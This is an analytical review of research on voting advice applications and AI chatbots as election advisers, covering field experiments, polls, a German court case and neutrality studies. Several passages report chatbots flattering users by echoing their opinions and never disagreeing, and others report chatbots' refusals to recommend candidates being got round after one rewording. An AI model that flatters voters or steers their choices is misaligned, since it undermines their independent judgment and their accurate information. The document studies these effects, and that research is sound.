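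The largest experiment in encouraging people to use a VAA took place around the 2024 European Parliament election. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before and after the vote, and invited a random half to use a VAA called EuroMPmatch. The invitation had no significant effect on turnout, on knowledge of parties and policies, or on how many people switched parties, which was about 18 percent in each group.

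### Why observational and experimental results differ

The simplest explanation is that politically engaged people are more likely both to use a VAA and to vote. In 2015, 26 percent of Swiss voters with a university degree used smartvote, compared with 14 percent of those without one. Researchers can adjust for education, but it is harder to account for everything else that leads someone to use a VAA. For turnout, this self-selection probably explains most of the gap between the two kinds of study.

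It can also inflate the apparent effect on vote choice, since people who are already thinking of leaving their party have more reason to consult a VAA. But the experiments can miss a real effect, partly because people don't always do what researchers ask. In a Swiss experiment that Germann and colleagues describe, 83 percent of the people assigned to use a VAA did so, but so did 69 percent of the comparison group. If using a VAA made people 5 points more likely to choose the top-ranked party, the two groups would differ by only 0.7 points. Many experiments have been too small to detect such a small difference.

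Another problem is that counting switchers can miss a VAA's influence. Suppose a VAA ranks the Greens first for two wavering voters, one who usually votes Green and one who usually votes Social Democrat. Both follow the advice, but only the second counts as a switcher. If the VAA keeps as many people with their old party as it moves to a new one, the number of switchers stays the same even though it has influenced many votes. When Germann and colleagues analysed their British data by counting switchers, they too found no effect, even among undecided voters. The null results on switching are therefore compatible with a modest effect on party choice. On turnout, however, studies with stronger designs have mostly found little or no effect.

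### Following the top-ranked party

Frese and colleagues' second analysis comes close to measuring deference. EuroMPmatch gave each party an agreement score and ranked the parties by it. The researchers compared parties that narrowly ranked first in a user's list with parties that narrowly missed first place. At that threshold, ranking first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers found no such jump when they tested false thresholds among people who had not been invited to use the VAA.

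Frese and colleagues conclude that voting advice applications improve the quality of vote switching, because users became more likely to choose the party closest to their views. That may be true when one party matches a user much better than the others do. But at the threshold where two parties swap first place, both match the user almost equally well, so choosing the first over the second brings the user's vote hardly any closer to their views. The jump in a party's chance of being chosen at that threshold mostly measures the effect of being ranked first.

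Using a ranking to break a near tie does the voter little harm, but it gives the designer some power. Suppose a new matching rule swapped the top two parties for 100,000 of a VAA's million users. If ranking a party first instead of second makes a user 4 percentage points more likely to vote for it, about 4,000 votes would move from one party to the other. The effect also seemed to be stronger when the top two parties were ideologically different, so these votes could move between parties with very different positions.

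In Frese and colleagues' experiment, the VAA EuroMPmatch did not increase support for any political camp. A VAA with different statements or a different matching rule could still favour one.

### Knowledge, exploration and polarization

VAA users may choose a party closer to their views without learning much about the parties' positions. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four usable studies of knowledge, and the combined effect was small and not statistically significant. One of the four, an experiment, did find a gain. Garzia and colleagues report a newer experiment in Belgium, in which a standard VAA did not improve young people's knowledge of party positions but one designed for young people did.

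The British experiment seems to show a clearer gain. People's sense of which parties were close to them moved toward the VAA's ranking, and the shift partly lasted after the election. Germann and colleagues count this as political knowledge, but someone who believed the ranking without looking at any policies would also score well, so the measure can't separate learning from deference. Asking people to name an issue on which they disagree with their top-ranked party would be a better test.

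Researchers can also look for independent reasoning by recording what people do with the results. In one of the 2026 studies that Garzia and colleagues summarise, Jensen, Isotalo and Tromborg tracked a representative sample of Danes as they used a VAA. Most people focused on the party they already preferred, but many also explored alternatives and spent considerable time comparing them. Undecided and politically interested people did this most. In Britain, undecided voters were also the ones whose votes the ranking changed, so some of that influence may have involved weighing alternatives. However, the two findings come from different countries and different tools, and spending time on a page does not necessarily mean thinking about its contents.

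Walder, Fivaz and Schwarz used smartvote data and a field experiment around the 2023 Swiss national election to test whether VAAs push people further into their own camp by showing them who agrees with them. They found partial evidence that using smartvote was associated with lower polarization, both in people's views and in their feelings about other parties. This may be because a ranking reminds voters that they share views with parties they dislike. As in the chatbot experiments, lower polarization is not in itself evidence of independence.

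### Who runs VAAs, and the Cologne case

More than half of voters used a VAA before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. People may accept political advice from a website partly because of who runs it. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) maintains Wahl-O-Mat. A non-profit network of researchers runs smartvote, while newspapers and public broadcasters offer popular VAAs in Belgium, Denmark and Finland.

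Outsiders can also check how a VAA works. Germann, Mendez and Gemenis published their formula, their method of choosing statements and their coding of party positions. Entering the same answers twice should produce the same ranking, which was not true of ChatGPT in the Hungarian tests.

Letting candidates state their own positions, as smartvote does, protects them from being misrepresented and gives voters something to hold them to later. But candidates may give popular answers that they don't intend to act on. Independent experts who assign positions instead have less reason to flatter voters, though they can misread a manifesto. A voting advice application could combine the two methods by having experts propose each position with a source and asking the party to confirm or dispute it.

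Public operators can still design a VAA unfairly. In May 2019, shortly before the European Parliament election, a court in Cologne ordered the bpb to take Wahl-O-Mat offline until it changed how the tool displayed results. DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reports that users could compare their answers with at most eight parties at a time. Volt Deutschland, a small party, brought the case, and the court agreed that the limit disadvantaged lesser-known parties and violated their constitutional right to equal opportunity. The bpb argued that it was technically unable to include significantly more parties, but DW reports that the court did not find this credible.

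The political scientist Stefan Marschall, whose team helps develop Wahl-O-Mat, regretted the decision. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* reports the objection that the tool covered every party, preselected none of them, and let users change their selection as often as they liked. This is a fair defence against the charge of deliberate bias, but a selection limit that is the same for every party still favours well-known ones, because voters have no reason to select a party they have never heard of, even if it is their best match.

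The dispute ended in a court settlement, after which the bpb wrote that it had committed to making the change and was working intensively on it. Volt had wanted to improve the Wahl-O-Mat rather than end it, and had a good chance of succeeding because the rule was visible and a single public body was responsible for it.

Small parties would find it much harder to bring such a case against a chatbot. In the Dutch audit, the chatbots' preference for two parties put the others at a far greater disadvantage than an eight-party display does. But no written rule produced that pattern, so a party would first have to run many tests to prove that it exists. The company could also change the model before the case was over, and a private company may not have the same constitutional duties toward parties as a government agency.

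### VAAs as a precedent for AI advisers

A VAA can influence voters only through their own stated views. If its designers wrongly record that a party opposes the rent cap, that party moves down the ranking for voters who support the cap and up for those who oppose it. The error pushes voters in different directions, whereas a shared verdict of "vote no" pushes them all the same way. A chatbot need not apply a fixed rule. It can introduce considerations the voter never mentioned, weight them according to its training, and do so differently for the next person.

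This restraint limits how much a VAA can support independent reasoning. A VAA takes the voter's answers as given, so someone who agrees with a rent cap gets the same ranking whether they have studied housing policy for years or never thought about it. The answers also may not be entirely the voter's own. Before Cyprus's 2023 presidential election, candidates completed a VAA on television, and Garzia and colleagues report that watching this moved voters' views closer to one candidate's, with mixed effects for others. A Socratic adviser would at least ask for reasons. Some VAAs now include chatbots that explain the statements.

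A popular VAA is also as much a shared influence on voters as a popular chatbot. If none of its statements mentions rents, rents have no effect on millions of rankings, and voters can't change that by weighting the statements. A chatbot, by contrast, can take up any issue a voter raises. None of these field studies measured whether people who use the same VAA make the same mistakes.

Operators could measure how much their own choices matter by randomly assigning users to one of several defensible matching rules, then comparing how the groups vote. This would not require deceiving anyone, and it would test freedom from steering more directly than any experiment so far. Operators could also draw each user's statements at random from a larger set, so no single selection reached the whole electorate. But two neighbours with identical views might then get different advice, which is hard to defend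 to a small party that ranked first for only one of them.

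## Trials of chatbots as sources of election information

To make chatbots more reliable as sources of election information, researchers have built some that work from a fixed set of documents.

These chatbots usually use retrieval-augmented generation. Developers divide party platforms, voter guides or similar documents into short passages. When a voter asks a question, such as whether a proposed rent cap covers new buildings, software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The chatbot can then cite the passages, or decline to answer if the documents don't cover the question. Developers can also tell the model not to recommend how to vote.

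A general chatbot has no fixed sources or role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who asked Claude about her ballot and got links to voter guides. But when she wondered how to stop one candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

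Retrieving documents makes a chatbot less likely to invent facts, but the software still selects what the voter reads. When asked about new construction, it might retrieve the opponents' argument and miss the supporters' reply. Outsiders can at least compare the answer with the documents.

### Knowledge of party positions

The political scientists Semra Sevi, Yamil Velez and colleagues built the VAA Bot, which discusses the issues each user cares about and retrieves its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. The largest, with 2,000 participants, took place close to the 2024 US election.

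According to Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, the chatbot improved users' knowledge of the parties' positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others. Users learned most about the topics they had chosen, so the chatbot's designers had less control over the agenda than the designers of a questionnaire do. But someone who asks only about rents may learn little about an issue they would have cared about if they had known of it.

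Party preference and voting intention hardly changed. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an early version of the research, also reports weaker effects on vote preferences and party evaluations than on knowledge. Sevi suggests that young Americans may not want to align with a party even when they know its positions, because the country's politics is so polarized. Sevi plans to repeat the study in Canada.

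### Knowledge and reasons a week later

Ash and colleagues came closer to testing independent reasoning when they compared a chatbot, BallotBot, with California's official voter guide. In October 2024, 1,463 voters each answered questions about one of three measures on the coming ballot, including Proposition 33, which would have let cities extend rent control to newly built homes. BallotBot drew its answers from the guide, so both groups had the same source and differed only in how they used it. In about 11 percent of exchanges, BallotBot replied that it could not find the requested information.

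A week later, 1,169 of the voters explained how they intended to vote and took another quiz, this time without either source. After the election, they reported how they had voted. The BallotBot column in the table shows the guide group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-depth questions right, with the source open | 76% | 89% |
| Quiz questions right a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |
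| Quality of written reasons a week later (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 33 | 53% | 62% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. It mostly shows that BallotBot made answers easier to look up, and about a third of the messages to it were quiz questions people had pasted in. A week later, BallotBot's users knew no more than the guide's readers.

It is reassuring that people who had used the chatbot could justify their intended votes in writing about as well as people who had used the guide. GPT-4 graded the reasons, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample. But Ash and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer an objection or respond to a new fact.

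About one person in seven chose to reopen their source during the week. Those who reopened the guide gave reasons that scored 0.8 points higher than other guide users' reasons, while those who reopened BallotBot did better on the quiz but did not give significantly better reasons. A guide may show readers arguments they would not have thought to ask a chatbot about. However, the people who reopened the guide may also have been more thoughtful to begin with.

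The experiment found no significant effect on votes. BallotBot may have had none, but the experiment cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide a close contest. For Proposition 33, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 points fewer yes votes to 22 points more. The estimates for the other two measures were 1 and 9 points, also toward yes. The average across all three measures is about 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13.

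### Candidates who match voters' views

Another chatbot for the 2024 election drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used this chatbot while others used whatever source they preferred. The chatbot's users reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy views. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports that users rated the information trustworthy and unbiased.

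The closer match suggests that the guide helped people vote according to their own views. For example, a supporter of rent control might have discovered that their preferred candidate opposed it and switched. But the match would also improve if people adopted the policy views of a candidate they already liked. A guide that consists largely of policy positions may also lead voters to give less weight to honesty or experience, which are legitimate reasons to choose a candidate.

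Comparing the guide with people's usual sources is realistic, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of its documents. A general chatbot or a plain Ballotpedia page might have worked as well.

The Stanford team plans a further trial with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant answers questions about a voter's own ballot. The trial would test whether the assistant gives voters the knowledge they need and how it compares with other tools. A second study would compare VoteMate with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality, and the kinds of election questions each will answer. Stanford Impact Labs lists both studies as plans and gives no results.

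### Chatbots combined with questionnaires

*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports three experiments with a chatbot added to a copy of StemWijzer, a Dutch voting advice application, so that people could ask about a statement before responding to it. Users could click to get a definition, the current situation, or equal numbers of arguments for and against, and they could also type their own questions. The researchers wrote all the answers and used AI only to recognise what people were asking. The AI often failed to do so, and only 48 percent of typed questions in the first experiment and 28 percent in the third got a correct response.

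The first two experiments, with 93 students and 144 members of the public, compared this tool with a questionnaire without a chatbot before the 2023 parliamentary election. In both, people with the chatbot felt they knew more about politics but did no better on a factual test. *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022), an earlier study of 229 people, found gains in both perceived and factual knowledge, but the two tools it compared also had different layouts. Voters who feel better informed without knowing more may be less inclined to check the advice.

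Students with the chatbot skipped statements or answered neutrally less often than students without it, 13.6 percent of the time compared with 18.8 percent. They may have understood the statements better, or the arguments may have pushed some of them to take a side.

The third experiment, with 159 people before the 2024 European Parliament election, replaced the bare questionnaire with one that offered the same information through ordinary links and buttons. The chatbot no longer had a measurable advantage, so the information seems to have mattered more than the conversation. People opened most kinds of information two or three times as often with the links and buttons as with the chatbot.

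*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial of a chatbot that replaced the questionnaire altogether. In the week before the same European election, 331 people used a version of GPT-4o that invited questions, asked for their views on ten policy statements, and then ranked the parties. The chatbot retrieved no documents, and the trial had no comparison group.

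Users typically spent about ten minutes with the chatbot, and only 39 percent responded to all ten statements. They tended to agree that they had gained political understanding. In follow-up interviews with ten of them, one said the conversation made them ask, "why am I actually for or against it?" Another had accepted the chatbot's recommendations at face value. Only when reminded that it could make errors did they notice that it had echoed their opinions and never disagreed. Zhu and colleagues found that participants reported having their opinions reinforced more often than challenged. The same chatbot prompted some people to reason and others to defer, but the study can't show which was more common because it had no comparison group or planted errors.

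### General chatbots compared with web search

Most people who ask AI about politics use a general chatbot. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports research by the UK's AI Security Institute on how common this is and what people learn. In the four days after the July 2024 general election, the researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters. About 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of the whole sample, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks. The question did not cover whether they had used the answers to decide how to vote.

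Of those who had used chatbots this way, 87 percent found them accurate and 47 percent said the chatbot had influenced their perspective.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,147 other people to research two of four political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. The topics were immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with eight true and eight false statements. With both tools, researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less, though the changes were under 0.2 points. People using a chatbot spent about 18 minutes on the research, compared with 20 for those using a search engine.

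Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search improved knowledge to the same extent. They found no sign of a difference, but their evidence that the effects are equal is weaker than they suggest. They decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so the true difference could be well outside the negligible range. At the upper end, it would be half as large as the average effect of doing research. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found a similar pattern in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no outside help, and about as much as with Google.

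Opinions changed in the British trial as well. Researching a topic increased agreement with progressive views and reduced agreement with conservative ones, by about as much with a search engine as with a chatbot. The facts may have favoured progressive positions on these topics, or chatbots and search results may draw on similar material with a similar slant.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to agree with users or to persuade them. Neither version changed beliefs measurably more than ordinary GPT-4o. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects may have cancelled out in the average. Experiments that measured whether people moved toward the chatbot's side have found that they clearly did.

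### Learning without a change of preference

The VAA Bot's results could mean that it informed voters and left the decision to them, as one would hope, or only that a brief conversation had little effect on anyone's politics.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 130 of them learn where a party stands on the rent cap. A fifth of those 130 think it over and change their preference, 16 toward the party and 10 away from it. The party's support rises by only 0.6 percentage points, even though 26 people reconsidered as the designers hoped. An experiment with 2,000 participants split evenly between a chatbot and a control group would almost certainly miss this change, because the margin of error on a vote share near one half is about 4 points. It would probably also miss a similar change if the 26 had simply deferred to the chatbot.

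A better test would check whether each person's preference moved toward the parties they had just learned they agreed with. It would also have the chatbot misstate some parties' positions. None of these trials did this deliberately, so they can't show whether users would have caught such mistakes.

None of the reported results measures how similar users' choices were to one another. In the Dutch experiments, privacy rules prevented the researchers from seeing whether people agreed with each statement. Ash and colleagues could use their quiz to look for correlated errors among BallotBot users. But because both groups relied on the same guide, comparing them would not reveal mistakes that came from the guide.

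## Surveys and usage data on which advisers voters choose

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers assigned people to an adviser and paid them to use it. Voters at home choose their own, so a design that protects independent judgment does not help those who choose a more agreeable app instead.

### How many voters consulted a chatbot in 2026

Only 8 percent of American adults were asking chatbots about the 2026 midterms in mid-October, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Earlier in the year, Pew had found that about half of adults use chatbots for something (Pew Research Center, 2026).

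*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of these chatbot users looked up candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The last group is about 3 percent of all adults, or roughly 8 million people. Probably fewer wanted to be told whom to vote for, because a suggestion about how to choose could also be a list of things to consider.

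If 3 percent of voters all followed the same chatbot's recommendation, they could overturn the other voters' majority only if it was narrower than about 51.5 to 48.5. Some contests are that close, but in most, a chatbot would need many more followers to decide the result.

Numbers were higher in other polls because their questions were broader. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults.

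| Poll | What people reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, October | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research, May | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Verasight, March | Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |
| Verasight, March | Being comfortable with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate | 37% |

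The 44 percent is probably too high an estimate of regular use. Verasight asked people for their reasons "when using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics", and those who never did could say so only by picking that answer from the list.

The last row comes from the same question as a widely quoted result, published in April, that 63 percent of adults were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Discomfort was similar among Republicans (59 percent), Democrats (63 percent) and independents (67 percent), but it differed by age. Almost half of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable, compared with 22 percent of those 65 and older. The question did not specify what kind of help the chatbot would give. Someone who would hate to be told how to vote might welcome a list of arguments about the rent cap, but could give only one answer to Verasight's question.

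Undecided voters were less likely than others to plan to use a chatbot. Among people with no preference between the parties in the congressional elections, 9 percent expected to use one, compared with 15 percent of those voting Democratic and 17 percent of those voting Republican. In the British experiment with a voting advice application, the voters swayed by the ranking were the undecided ones, so chatbots may mostly reach people whose votes are harder to change.

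All three polls ended before Election Day, so they miss people who first thought of asking a chatbot when they had the ballot in front of them. They also don't show how often people followed the advice.

### Requests for recommendations

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a New York Times article from the summer, describes voters who did ask for a verdict. Claude declined to tell Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter mentioned earlier, whom to vote for in the mayoral race. It gave advice only after Taylor asked for progressive sources and strategic options instead. Chris Johnson, a libertarian Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT resisted until Johnson told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor.

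The chatbot's refusal led both voters to state a political criterion rather than reason through the choice alone, and the chatbot then gave them an answer that fit their politics. This is arguably better than an unexplained verdict, since the voters supplied the values. But neither had to think about whether the criterion was a good one, and a refusal that people can get around by rewording the question once mostly deters those who give up easily.

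Saving time was a large part of the appeal. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor and finished the whole ballot with Claude in less than half an hour. He called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done," though his confidence could have come equally from learning a lot or from not noticing what was missing. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, spent one hour on a ballot instead of about 20 hours, and checked some of Claude's links before voting. Johnson felt "a bit lazy" and was not sure that everything was correct. These people may not be typical, because reporters look for good stories, but they show how differently voters can use the same kind of tool.

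NPR also found voters using chatbots for contests that get little news coverage. Voters in these contests have few other sources to check the answers against. Yamil Velez, a political scientist who helped build the VAA Bot, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun to publish material in formats that chatbots use more readily, such as bullet points. A candidate may therefore be able to bias the advice without help from the company that built the chatbot.

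### Shared and default advisers

Chatbot use is concentrated in one product. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* (2026) cites Pew's finding that 44 percent of adults have used ChatGPT for any purpose, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI. About nine in ten chatbot users have therefore used ChatGPT. By these figures, the average user has tried about two of the four, so many voters could easily ask a second model about the rent cap. Asking Copilot as well as ChatGPT would add little, because Copilot shares OpenAI's models.

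Even more voters get AI answers without choosing an adviser. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI-written summary above its results. According to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), 60 percent of adults say they read these summaries.

The group was testing Google's answers to election questions in early 2026 when Google began replacing many of the summaries with lists of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words and cited 3.7 sources each, while the new lists averaged 9.6 links and gave no explanation. States United criticised the change because the lists did not recommend official election websites. The effect on voters' independence is harder to judge, because a voter who opens several links depends less on one model's selection, while one who opens only the top link depends on Google's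 ranking. In either case, a single company changed what a large part of the electorate would read without giving voters a say.

### The PARETO study

People generally approve of balance when surveyed about it. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, 63 percent said it was extremely or very important that factual information provide more than one viewpoint. Only 21 percent said the same about including information they agreed with. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the study behind the PARETO dataset, is the largest test of whether people also like balanced answers when they read them.

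The study defines neutrality by how people on opposite sides of an issue rate an answer. Let s₁ be the average approval of an answer among supporters of the rent cap and s₂ the average among opponents. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer, which the study calls the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

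y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose a refusal to discuss the cap scores 0.40 with both sides, a chatbot's usual answer scores 0.70 with supporters and 0.60 with opponents, and a two-sided answer scores 0.68 and 0.67. The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the two-sided answer, so a model can't achieve neutrality by being equally useless to everyone. The other two answers are on the frontier, and the two-sided answer is the neutral one because its gap is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the usual answer.

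The researchers chose 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each dispute they took ten questions based on real Reddit posts, some neutral and some strongly slanted. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the tradeoffs. This produced 1,600 answers in total.

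Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
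| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues, while no other answer did so on more than 15 percent. However, it was only the best of eight answers, and a better-written one might have pleased both sides more.

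Averaged over all issues, approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 percent below approval of an answer that took the person's side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The researchers attribute these larger gaps to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin."

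People's fairness ratings fell by 2 percent at most. They apparently recognised that the balanced answer was about as fair as the one that took their side, but still liked it somewhat less.

#### The lean of the usual answers

Liberals rated the usual answers of every model except Grok higher than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. General distrust of AI among conservatives is unlikely to explain this, because they rated the balanced answer about as highly as liberals did. The lean also varied by issue, with most models' usual answers rated higher by conservatives on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech. Grok's average gap was small, but its answers leaned strongly toward liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and toward conservatives on others, such as deportation.

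Instructing GPT-5.4 to present both sides reduced the approval gap between liberals and conservatives from 0.12 to 0.01, which shows that the model could write more balanced answers than it usually did. Approval rose by 0.08 among conservatives and fell by 0.03 among liberals, so a company that made this change might get complaints from liberals, who had approved most of the usual answers.

#### Neutrality and independence

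An answer can win equal approval from both sides without preserving their independence. Both might approve of an answer that omits the exemption for new buildings, and so share the mistake. The definition also depends on who counts as a side. The researchers assumed two sides per issue, but they suggest a rule for finding the sides from survey data instead. Under this rule, an answer with room for *k* positions should represent the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population.

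According to the study, a neutral adviser may sometimes change people's minds. An adviser that never did would have to hide the facts most likely to change the user's view. This is a good argument against treating every change of opinion as steering.

It also argues that one source everyone trusts is better than several conflicting ones, each trusted by its own camp. A single trusted source may help people argue from the same facts, but it would reduce statistical independence. The researchers do want several broadly trusted models rather than one, though different models often share mistakes.

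### From approving of an answer to choosing an adviser

Many people might leave a balanced adviser even if it loses only a little approval on average. PARETO's participants never saw a balanced answer and an agreeable one side by side, and the average loss of about 0.06 could reflect very different patterns of preference. Each step on the five-point rating scale is worth 0.25. If 24 percent of people rated the agreeable answer one step higher and the rest rated the two equally, the average difference would be 0.06, and about a quarter of users would have a reason to switch. But the average could be the same if everyone liked the agreeable answer very slightly better and this raised only some people's ratings by a step, in which case everyone would have a reason to switch.

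Small preferences add up when people choose an adviser repeatedly. Suppose everyone starts with a balanced adviser, and each week 5 percent of its users move to an agreeable one while 1 percent of the agreeable one's users move back. After a year, only about 20 percent would be using the balanced adviser, even though few people switch in any given week.

Participants who approved of an answer also tended to say they would use the model again, but they were predicting their own behavior after reading one answer, with no alternative on offer. Balanced advisers could do better in real use than the survey suggests, since people may tire of flattery or catch an agreeable adviser in a mistake. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

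He and colleagues offered people a choice between two partisan fact-checking chatbots, and most chose their own side's. That choice is closer to the one voters face, but it did not include a balanced chatbot. Park and colleagues' participants modestly preferred advice that went against their expected decision, but only when they could read the replies before choosing. People normally choose an app without reading its replies first.

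### Preferences for agreeable and effortless advice

The clearest experimental evidence that people like sycophancy comes from personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss interpersonal conflicts with an AI model, including real ones from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

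People defending their own conduct in a quarrel with a friend have more to lose from criticism than people deciding how to vote on a rent cap, and a voter may want to know the other side's case. The result is still a reason for caution about judging advisers by user ratings, because people gave higher ratings to the advice that served them worse.

People can also dislike an adviser for making them work, even if it never disagrees with them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this before modern chatbots existed. Participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click for it. Overall, people followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But the designs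 that reduced overreliance most got the least favourable ratings.

The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed thinking hard. If the same is true of Socratic advisers, the voters who would choose one are probably those who need it least.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for similar problems in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. It defines disempowerment as a user coming to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and was more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal messages and seemed to send them word for word, much like a voter copying an adviser's recommendations onto a ballot.

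Users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. However, only some users rate conversations, and an AI system classified the conversations from their text alone, so the study could rarely confirm what happened to users afterwards. The overall rate also doesn't apply directly to voting advice, because a short exchange in which a voter asks whom to vote for and gets a name might look harmless in a transcript even though the voter is deferring to the AI.

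These studies make it unlikely that competition for users will favour the designs that best protect independence. PARETO is evidence that a plain balanced answer is popular enough to survive that competition on most issues. Advisers that demand effort from users are less likely to survive it, because no comparable study has found that people like them nearly as much as an adviser that just answers.

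### Remedies for weak demand and the charge of paternalism

The easiest remedy is to change the default. A chatbot could answer "How should I vote on the rent cap?" with the case on each side, then offer a recommendation to anyone who still wants one. Most people would read at least some of the arguments, and nobody would have to go to another app for a recommendation. But whoever sets the default can change it, as Google did with its election answers, and a company losing users to a more agreeable competitor would have a strong reason to do so.

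A second remedy is for the chatbot to ask which way the voter is leaning, and why, before it gives a verdict. This takes perhaps a minute and records the voter's opinion before the advice, so a company could count how often its users abandon their first view. The evidence on whether it reduces deference is mixed. Deciding first was one of the designs in the 2021 experiment, but it did not reduce deference in the 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Many voters would also type "not sure" to get past the question.

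A publicly provided adviser would not have to compete for users by being agreeable. Wahl-O-Mat's popularity suggests that millions of people will work through dozens of statements if they trust the operator and get a result at the end. But that result is a ranking, so the tool's popularity isn't evidence that people would use a public adviser that withheld one. Public funding can keep such an adviser available, but can't ensure that people choose it over ChatGPT, which is already on their phones.

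Regulation could apply the same rule to every company, so none would lose users by adopting it alone. A narrow rule might require chatbots to disclose when they are using a profile of the voter, or to offer a balanced answer alongside any recommendation. A broader one could ban recommendations, as Brazil's electoral court did. Broader rules give a government that is itself up for election more control over what voters may ask.

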